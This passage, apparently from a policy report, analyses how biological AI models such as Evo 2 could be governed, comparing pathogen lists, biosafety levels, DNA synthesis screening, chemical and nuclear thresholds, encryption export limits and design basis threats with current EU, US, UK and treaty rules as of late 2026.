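Much of this value, however, does not require giving the weights to everyone. Arc also reports more than eight million requests to hosted versions of two Evo 2 models. Requests are not comparable with downloads, because one downloaded copy can handle any number of requests, but the figure shows that hosted access is useful to many people. An interface can allow fine-tuning, and vetted researchers can still get the full weights when they need to check or modify a model. Some companies already divide access this way. According to Carter and Butchello, EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an interface and a smaller version openly for academic research; anyone can use AlphaFold 3 through an interface, but only non-commercial researchers can download it.

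Restrictions would be wasteful for the many tools with little pathogen-relevant capability, as defenders of openness rightly argue, and NTI's framework leaves tools at the lowest risk level open. The case for restricted, hosted access is more convincing for the few models that could plausibly help cause a pandemic, provided that hosting is affordable and scientists outside rich institutions can use them.

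Trump and colleagues suggest an "embargo window", a period before release when the developer knows about a worrying capability and others still have time to prepare. A written plan would state what triggered the delay, who will examine the model and what must happen before release, such as an independent audit or an update to DNA screening. The plan could also include a public explanation of the residual risk. They think a fixed 30 days, the maximum in a US order on early government access to AI models for cybersecurity, is a poor measure of readiness in biology. They also warn that a company could use the delay to protect its commercial position, so the plan should name someone other than the developer to decide when the delay ends.

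## How other dual-use fields set their limits

The NRC left sabotage out of its nuclear safety goals because nobody could measure the risk. Instead, the agency describes an attacker and requires each plant to be able to stop one like that. Regulators in other dual-use fields also lack failure rates for deliberate misuse. Most similarly fix a list, a quantity or an assumed attacker, and require precautions in proportion. They almost never state how much risk may remain.

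### Lists of pathogens and toxins

The US select agent rules apply to about 60 pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The health and agriculture departments decide what goes on the list and by law must review it at least every two years. A laboratory that wants to keep anything on the list must register, accept inspections and submit its staff to FBI vetting. The Congressional Research Service describes these as the only broad federal rules on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable legal penalties.

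Congress extended the rules from transfers to possession in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, and vetting is a weak defence against such an insider. The rules have also failed to prevent mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army site in Utah had for years shipped live anthrax bacteria to dozens of laboratories because its staff believed the bacteria were dead.

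A list of named organisms can also cover too little or too much. The virus that causes COVID-19 was on no list when it appeared, and the health department did not add certain laboratory-made coronaviruses related to it until November 2021. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe a 2004 law with the opposite problem. The law made synthesising the smallpox virus without permission a serious crime, and defined that virus to include anything with at least 85% of its gene sequence. This definition arguably covers the related virus used in smallpox vaccine. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law and asked the government to explore regulating biological agents by what they do, not by name.

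AI design makes the gap in such lists matter more, because nobody can list a virus that does not exist yet. The AI-designed phages are harmless to people, so their absence from the list did no damage. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that governments should still build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates a more dangerous design.

### Biosafety levels

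Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 requires little more than good laboratory practice, while level 4 requires sealed rooms and either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. A laboratory chooses the level by assessing the organism and the planned work. Each level specifies practices and equipment that an inspector can check, but gives no figure for the chance of an infection.

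In the US, biosafety levels come from a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The manual is officially guidance, but funding conditions make much of it binding for many laboratories. The agencies published the fifth edition in 2009 and the sixth in 2020, which is a long gap for a fast-changing field.

Biosafety levels depend on people following the procedures. In 2014, CDC staff moved anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead into laboratories with less protection, potentially exposing dozens of colleagues. Nobody became ill. In 2004, the SARS virus infected workers at a laboratory in Beijing and spread to people outside, one of whom died.

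Private laboratories with no federal funding can often ignore the manual. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want graded biosafety requirements to apply to every laboratory, including cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

### Reviewing dangerous pathogen research

The US government reviews some experiments before funding them. Its first such policy, in 2012, covered 15 named agents and seven kinds of experiment. A 2017 policy added a review of work "reasonably anticipated" to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the health department had not clearly defined that phrase, so institutions could interpret it differently.

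A 2024 policy combined earlier policies and covered many more pathogens. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told the White House science office to write a replacement policy.

The replacement is the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. Work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs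 the health system. The government will not fund such work. Research that only might meet the definition can get federal money if an independent review body finds that it does not.

This policy comes closer to a risk threshold than any of the other regimes, because it refers to both likelihood and severity. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't define "non-trivial" with a number, so one reviewer might set the cutoff at a 1-in-100 chance and another at 1 in 100,000. Experts have disagreed by far more than that about the risk from altered influenza viruses.

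Scientists' early reactions were mixed. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy partly addresses this concern, since reviewers must weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures and can finish urgent reviews within 30 days.

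The policy is enforced through funding, so an institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers said their work was not covered. The policy does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, and it states that stopping such research would require a new law.

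Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to give institutions guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 funding suspension continues until agencies publish their guidance and the review system exists. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. A developer could therefore train and publish a dangerous model without breaching the policy, while a laboratory that built one of its designs might lose its funding. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring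 AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor AI in biology.

### DNA orders and the 50-letter limit

Companies that sell synthetic DNA started screening orders voluntarily, and Epstein and colleagues trace the practice to the early 2000s. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist using an invented company name bought a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome, which added to the pressure for common rules. The US government published its first guidance in 2010 and has since changed the minimum length to screen, the sequences that count as a concern and the consequences of ignoring the rules:

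| US rules | Length to screen | Sequences of concern | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | 200 base pairs | Those unique to regulated agents | Voluntary |
| 2023 guidance | 50 nucleotides | Any that contribute to disease or toxicity | Voluntary |
| 2024 framework | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | Regulated agents, then a wider set | Condition of federal research funding |
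| November 2026 policy | 50 nucleotides | A list and algorithm kept by a federal agency | Condition of federal research funding |

*Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, explains the move to a screening limit of 50 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) as a response to advances in the technology. Nobody calculated the limit from an acceptable level of harm. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes 50 as a compromise between technical feasibility and practicality. Software is more accurate on longer sequences, so a lower limit would mean more false alarms.

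Deciding which sequences to flag is harder than deciding what length to screen. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, researchers ran 1.1 million test sequences through four screening systems, which agreed on more than 80% of them. The test set deliberately included harmless relatives of controlled pathogens, so the systems probably disagree less often on ordinary orders. The researchers then worked with specialists on shared rules for which sequences to flag. The rules cover viruses with pandemic potential in humans, controlled toxins and some classes of low-risk genes. Even agreed rules may miss AI-designed sequences that resemble no known threat.

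The November 2026 policy requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers could previously vouch for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will now set standards for screening systems and check those systems. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NIST will also run adversarial tests of suppliers. A benchtop synthesiser, which prints DNA in the buyer's laboratory, will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

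Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from anyone. A supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. This helps explain why parts of the industry want regulation. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. Cotton's office lists the DNA makers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter calling for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and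 Recordkeeping* (2026).

The House has its own bipartisan bill. Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 lapse with the current Congress, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative hopes the next Congress will pass a combined version. The Initiative wants binding rules within a year of enactment, because a new president could withdraw the current policy, and a review every two years, because that policy requires one only every four. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks US rules could spread abroad without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell to American customers.

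### Weighing chemicals and nuclear material

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, divides chemicals of concern into three schedules. A country must declare its facilities to an international inspectorate when they exceed certain yearly amounts:

| Schedule | Civilian use | Amount that requires a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little | 100 grams at a research or medical laboratory |
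| 2 | Moderate | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Large-scale industry | 30 tonnes |

The thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention depend on commercial use as well as danger. Far less than the 30-tonne threshold for a Schedule 3 chemical could kill many people, but factories use so much that a limit of a few kilograms would overwhelm inspectors. The convention also caps each country's total holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes at one tonne.

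In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a family missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals. Member countries agreed to add such agents in November 2019, and the change, the first ever made to the schedules, took effect in June 2020. The attack was already illegal because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended to cause harm, whether or not it is listed. This general ban is an effective backup when the schedules lag behind new agents, but it did not ensure that countries complied. Syria joined in 2013 and gave an incomplete declaration, and international investigators later concluded that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks.

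International rules on guarding nuclear material also use weight. The strictest category starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and smaller amounts need less protection. A thief could get around this by taking smaller amounts from several less protected sites. Still, weight is a useful basis for rules because bomb material is scarce and hard to make, and regular measurements can reveal that some has gone missing.

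### Encryption and the 40-bit key

For much of the 1990s, the US limited exports of encryption software by the length of its keys. A key is a secret string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In 1992 the government agreed to approve ordinary commercial software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, a length that allows about a trillion possible keys. Officials wanted foreigners to have encryption that American intelligence agencies could break.

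In 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computers to break a 40-bit encryption key in about eight days, and in 1997 a Berkeley graduate student broke one in under four hours. By then the US government was letting companies export software with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, but in 1998 a campaign group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days. The government dropped the key-length limit on exports of most retail software in January 2000.

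An encryption key of fixed length becomes weaker over time even if the software doesn't change. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the key loses the equivalent of one bit of strength in that time, so an extra 16 bits should last 24 years. However, a specialised machine eliminated that margin in about three years.

The US export rules on encryption also failed because people can copy software. The rules did not apply to print, so supporters of PGP, a strong encryption program, legally exported its source code as books, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages. Foreign customers of American companies got weaker encryption. In 2015, researchers found that many websites were vulnerable because they still supported the old export-grade keys.

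The 2023 threshold of 10²³ computing operations for biological models had a similar weakness. As training methods and data improve, models below the threshold can do more. A regulator could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would also bring in more models that are harmless.

### Describing the attacker

A design basis threat describes the attacker that a site must be able to withstand. For US nuclear power plants, the NRC's public version describes a well-trained and determined group with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, possibly helped by an insider or a cyberattack. The exact numbers and equipment are secret. Each plant must face a mock assault at least once every three years.

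The NRC strengthened the description after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and put the new version into its regulations in 2007. It left out an attack by a large aircraft, which it addressed through other requirements. The Government Accountability Office had criticised the process in 2006. NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected, which made it look as if the agency was considering what companies could afford to defend against as well as what terrorists might do.

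The NRC does not require plants to be able to repel an enemy state, because it leaves that to the government. Some risk therefore remains from attackers stronger than the one described, and nobody states how large it is. Suppose ten groups consider attacking a plant and nine are weaker than the attacker described. A plant that passes every test should stop those nine, but the tests don't measure how likely the tenth is to attack or how many people it would kill.

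A demanding description of the threat also does not protect a site if its defences do not work. The Energy Department has its own design basis threat for nuclear weapons sites. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at one in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building full of highly enriched uranium. Investigators found broken cameras and guards who had become used to false alarms.

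### A hybrid of nuclear and cyber risk

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue in their August 2026 report for Harvard's Belfer Center that biological risk increasingly resembles a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risk, though it remains distinct from both. As with nuclear risk, the harm could be catastrophic and states are among the possible attackers. As with cyber risk, threats are widely dispersed, change quickly and are hard to trace, and defenders must keep responding to new methods of attack.

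The argument that nuclear controls do not transfer well to biology rests on four differences. Biology has no equivalent of an enrichment plant, where inspectors can watch a scarce material being made. The same biological tools and techniques serve both vaccine research and weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the nuclear treaties, has no inspectors or system for verifying compliance. And private companies under commercial pressure lead the development of biological technology, while governments have kept control of nuclear weapons.

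The second contrast is somewhat overstated, because an enrichment plant can also produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Nuclear inspectors handle this by measuring how much uranium enters and leaves the plant and how enriched it is. The more basic difference is therefore that biology has no scarce material to measure.

Biological risk differs from cyber risk in three ways. Many criminals carry out cyberattacks because they can make money from them, whereas biological weapons mostly attract people with ideological or political motives. A company that neglects cybersecurity may become a victim itself, so it has a reason to pay for protection, but the harm from a biological attack would fall mainly on the public. Pathogens also reproduce, so a single release could kill millions.

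Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that biology will be harder to govern than either nuclear or cyber technology. Their argument is persuasive on prevention, because regulators have no material to account for and no companies with a strong interest in protecting themselves. It is less conclusive about overall risk, which also depends on how many people try to cause harm. That number should be low because biological attacks are not profitable.

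### Which devices suit a model that can be copied

Lists are useful for screening DNA orders and deciding which data to leave out of training, because both tasks require software to compare sequences against a reference. They are a poor way to define dangerous models, because they would miss fine-tuned versions and new designs. A general ban on harmful purposes, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, could supplement the lists. It would make it easier to prosecute a user, but it would not help a developer decide whether to publish a model.

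Limits on quantity, such as kilograms of uranium, have no real counterpart for biological foundation models, because a model can be copied while the original stays intact, and one copy is as useful as a thousand. Counting computing operations or parameters measures the effort of making a model, but doesn't limit how often people use it afterwards. The nearest equivalent to a controlled stock is the number of requests a user may send to a hosted model, which the operator can ration. Even then, a single well-chosen request might matter more than thousands of routine ones.

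Graded precautions like biosafety levels transfer fairly well to hosted models, but not to models that anyone can download. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four risk levels for managed access already follow this graded approach.

An assumed attacker is the most promising of these devices because it needs neither a list of future designs nor an estimate of how often people will attack. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) used the idea for AI generally, defining five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. A biological standard could describe an attacker's training, money, time, data and AI agents, and whether an insider is helping. Assessors could then play that attacker, using harmless stand-in tasks, as mock attackers do at nuclear plants. This would define the limits on budget and skill that assessors need to judge how far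 someone could modify a model.

For open weights, the description would have to include an attacker who has removed the model's safeguards and can use better AI agents developed in later years. If the model could substantially help such an attacker cause a pandemic, the developer should not publish the weights.

Someone must also choose how capable an attacker to plan for, and that choice implicitly decides how much risk to accept. The 2006 criticism of the NRC is a reason to let developers comment on the description of the attacker but not weaken it. Threats from foreign governments need separate treatment. A university group could not protect its weights from a determined intelligence agency, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues doubt that screening DNA orders would stop a state weapons programme. If a model would be dangerous in a hostile state's hands, the government would have to help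 guard it or have it kept somewhere more secure than a university.

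## Who sets the rules for biological models now

If a university built a model too dangerous to publish, no public body would be responsible for guarding it, and probably no law would prohibit publishing it. As of early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom clearly requires developers to test a specialised biological model for pathogen-relevant capability before releasing it. There are laws on advanced AI, several of which mention biological weapons, but legislators wrote them mainly for general-purpose models.

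### The European Union's test of generality

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, Evo 2 probably does not qualify. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (the same figure as the revoked US threshold for biological models) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training Evo 2 took about 20 times that much computation, but the model generates only DNA. The guidelines also give an example of a large weather model that is too specialised to count. A lawyer could still argue that Evo 2 meets the Act's definition, since it scores mutations, finds genes and writes new DNA.

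Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risk, protect the model weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and Evo 2 used about a fifth of that. A successor of the same size would exceed the threshold if it trained on about 42 trillion letters of DNA, less than five times as many as Evo 2. These duties would apply only if it also counted as general-purpose.

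The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. An annex to the Act lists the criteria it should consider and mentions biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, so legislators had evidently thought about biological models. However, the Commission can designate only models that already count as general-purpose, so it can use this power on biological models only if it interprets "general-purpose" more broadly than its guidelines suggest. Many university groups could also rely on an exemption for models developed and used solely for scientific research, though it is less clear whether a model released openly for commercial use would qualify.

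GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model, almost certainly falls under the Act because it works in language, while Evo 2 probably falls outside it. The difference depends on the kind of output each model produces and has little to do with how much either could help someone make a pathogen.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way for developers of models with systemic risk to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must consider four kinds of systemic risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. For each kind, they must define and justify their own criteria for accepting the risk, usually as measurable tiers of capability. The code does not specify how strict these criteria should be or what level of expected harm they should correspond to.

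GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that providers keep "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the EU's AI Office. Providers use different methods, baselines and formats, so their results are hard to compare. They also give less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes than to the standard public version of a model, although such programmes may change the model's biological risk considerably. The AI Office has limited information about how providers respond to worrying findings. GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. Some recommendations would need new guidance or a revised Code.

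Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may struggle to justify fining a company that followed criteria the company itself chose, unless those criteria were plainly unreasonable.

### California, New York and Illinois

Despite federal opposition to state regulation, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, should write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to do so. The copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must have a broad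 training dataset and be "designed for generality of output".

Evo 2's developer is based in California, but training the model used only about a fiftieth of the computation limit. A model with the same number of parameters would have to train on about 420 trillion letters of DNA to reach the limit, roughly 45 times as many as Evo 2 did.

The computation count includes later fine-tuning, so a biology version of a frontier model is itself a frontier model. But a developer seems to have duties only if it used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation itself. A laboratory that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model on viral data would not have those duties. This saves small groups a lot of paperwork, but nobody has to assess the modified version.

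SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers harm from expert-level help with a biological weapon, among other routes, but not from accidents during legitimate biological research.

The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. HSE's limit for British industrial sites uses almost the same death toll but also sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California instead leaves large developers to define thresholds in their own frameworks.

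One exclusion deals well with the problem of moving baselines. It lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already public in similar form, but only if that information is available "from a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore cite a textbook as the public source, but not a rival's chatbot. A similar rule would be useful for biological models too.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the definition covers only incidents that have already caused harm. For example, stealing a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and a thief might keep a stolen model for years before using it.

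New York's version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definitions and limit of 10²⁶ operations. It shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. Those developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of their revenue, and up to $3 million for later ones. The law exempts accredited New York universities doing academic AI research. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

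California's legislature acknowledged in its law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. It must keep them aimed at the frontier of AI development, so the review seems unlikely to extend the law to a small biological model.

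### Federal agencies and orders

Congress has not given any agency broad authority over AI in biology, as the Congressional Research Service noted in November 2026. The two White House biosecurity policies from 2026 mostly apply once someone plans to build a design in a laboratory or orders the DNA. Secrecy law doesn't cover the earlier stages either. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that US law classifies certain nuclear information from the moment it is created, but has no equivalent for biological tools or their output.

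The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US federal office most directly concerned with the safety of biological models. It tests AI models under voluntary agreements with companies. In October 2024, under its earlier name, it asked the public how to assess the safety of AI models built for chemistry and biology, a rare case of a US agency addressing specialised models directly. In January 2025 it added material on chemical and biological misuse to its draft voluntary guidance for developers. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a 2025 briefing from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, still found no government guidance on which biological risks were most important to evaluate.

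CAISI also has no statute of its own, so the Commerce Department can change the center's mission, as it did in 2025. A draft bill from June 2026 would establish CAISI in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft could also override state laws on frontier developers, including California's.

An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls in its dispute with Anthropic over Claude Fable, and the company's two most advanced models were unavailable until July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

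Export controls can cover biological models as well as general-purpose ones, so Commerce could in principle use them on one that a company keeps on its own servers. They would be much less useful against a university, because US export rules generally don't apply to published software. Officials would have to learn about the model and act before its release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that Commerce consider export restrictions on some biological training data, which would let it act earlier.

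The White House has also relied on agreements with the largest developers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on September 29, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a new White House Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence. The force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An academic group publishing a protein model is not a frontier developer in the usual sense, so the deadline would give it no reason to hire an auditor.

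### Three bills in Congress

At the start of December there were three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The July version of Democrat Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not have covered today's biological models. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Above that limit, larger developers would have more duties. The middle tier would start at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the bill. A drug company could spend that much and still have no duties if its model did not exceed the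 computation limit. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, which Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff's office says the bill targets the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. That wording suggests general-purpose models, but a small biological model could be dangerous without being near the frontier. The bill's definitions would determine whether such a model needed approval.

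The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government safety standards. Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill as creating requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence", so it too seems aimed at general-purpose models. Jacobs says it is built to adapt as the technology changes, which might let a regulator include biological models later. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

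A separate threshold for biological models would be easy to add to any of these bills, and the revoked 2023 order offers a precedent. Setting one that covers the risky small models without burdening hundreds of harmless projects would be harder. The sponsors have time to work on this, because they will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

A few other bills deal with biology more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senate bill S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and it includes a proposal to guard against the unintended use of AI in developing biological threats. Another bill, S. 4069, would have NIST set standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models. Those standards could help medical research, but without controls on sensitive data they could also speed up the development of dangerous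 capabilities.

### Britain's research laboratory

The UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab on October 24, 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, largely in model credits, computing and technical support. Basecamp Research, a British company, will give the lab access to its biological models.

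The announcement does not give the lab any power to inspect a model, demand information from a developer or stop a release. The lab will help the medicines regulator prepare to regulate AI-designed medicines, which is different from preventing misuse of the models that design them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for biological risks, but it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily.

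The lab could still be useful to a future regulator, since few public bodies have staff who understand both AI and biology. It could, for example, design the harmless stand-in tasks that assessors need. But if the lab ever had to judge OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, it would be assessing companies that supply up to two-thirds of its initial resources.

### A treaty and a working group

Nearly every country has joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose rather than a list of agents, so it covers a pathogen designed with AI. A university would not breach the convention by publishing a biological model for research, even if a government later breached it by using that model in a weapons programme.

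The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, which must prevent banned activities on their territory. A country could cite this duty as a reason to regulate biological models, but the treaty does not require this or specify an acceptable level of risk. Member countries set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, and its topics include a regular process for reviewing scientific advances. Such a process could alert governments to new models without giving anyone authority over them.

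The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, run a separate working group on how to evaluate AI for biological risk. No developer has to follow its advice, but the group could encourage American and Chinese developers to use similar tests. This would make their results easier to compare and give governments a starting point if they later wanted a common standard.

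### Who decides by default

Where no rule applies, whoever trained a biological model, usually a university group, decides what to do with it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that access to biological tools depends on voluntary company policies and academic norms of openness, and that there is no government-supported standard framework.

Those norms can influence even a large company. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server, so scientists could not run or adapt the model themselves. After heavy criticism from researchers, the company released the code for running it and made the parameters available to eligible non-commercial researchers on request. Independent scientists need this kind of access to check results. But Google DeepMind made both decisions itself, and no public body had to agree that either was safe.

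Scientists have also tried to regulate themselves. In 2024 more than 100 protein designers signed voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI, including one to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The commitments set no risk threshold, so signatories have to decide for themselves whether a powerful model is too risky to publish.

Funders could intervene earliest, since they can set conditions before anyone trains a model. The US National Institutes of Health already sets conditions on access to some human genetic data. Researchers need a committee's approval for higher-risk datasets and can use the most sensitive data only in a cloud environment, without downloading them. A funder could similarly require a short risk assessment before a grantee publishes a model's weights. This would reach many university groups without a new law, but it would miss privately funded projects,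 and a group might choose a funder with fewer conditions.

Journals usually become involved later. In 2003 a group of leading editors agreed that a journal should change or reject a paper if the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the benefits. The best-known test came in late 2011, when a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of two influenza studies, one of them from Ron Fouchier's laboratory. The editors delayed publication while experts and officials debated the risk. The board then supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

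A journal would have far less control over a biological model than over a paper. The Arc Institute released Evo 2's weights in February 2025 with a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, and the journal version came out in 2026. An editor who found the model too dangerous could have rejected the paper but could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. Preprint servers can act sooner. The biology server bioRxiv checks submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk, but its staff see only the paper, because the weights are usually hosted on another site.

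Hosting platforms are therefore better placed to control access to the weights. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, lets developers approve each person who wants to download a model. The developer normally chooses whether to turn this on. A platform could require it for certain biological models, but it would need to know which ones are risky. Developers could also move to a site with looser rules.

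Courts may decide after harm has occurred whether a biological model's developer is liable. Ordinary negligence law does not depend on a computation threshold, so a victim could sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also discuss strict liability, under which even a careful developer would have to pay, and compare it with the traditional rule for people who keep wild animals. They think current liability law alone is probably not enough, and the size of the possible harm is a good reason to agree. A small research group could never pay for the damage from a pandemic, so full liability would deter it little more than the threat of bankruptcy. A victim would also have trouble proving which of several similar open models an attacker had used.

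The table summarises the position as of early December 2026. Coverage refers to specialised biological models such as Evo 2.

| Body | Instrument | Binding force | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Law | Probably none under current guidelines |
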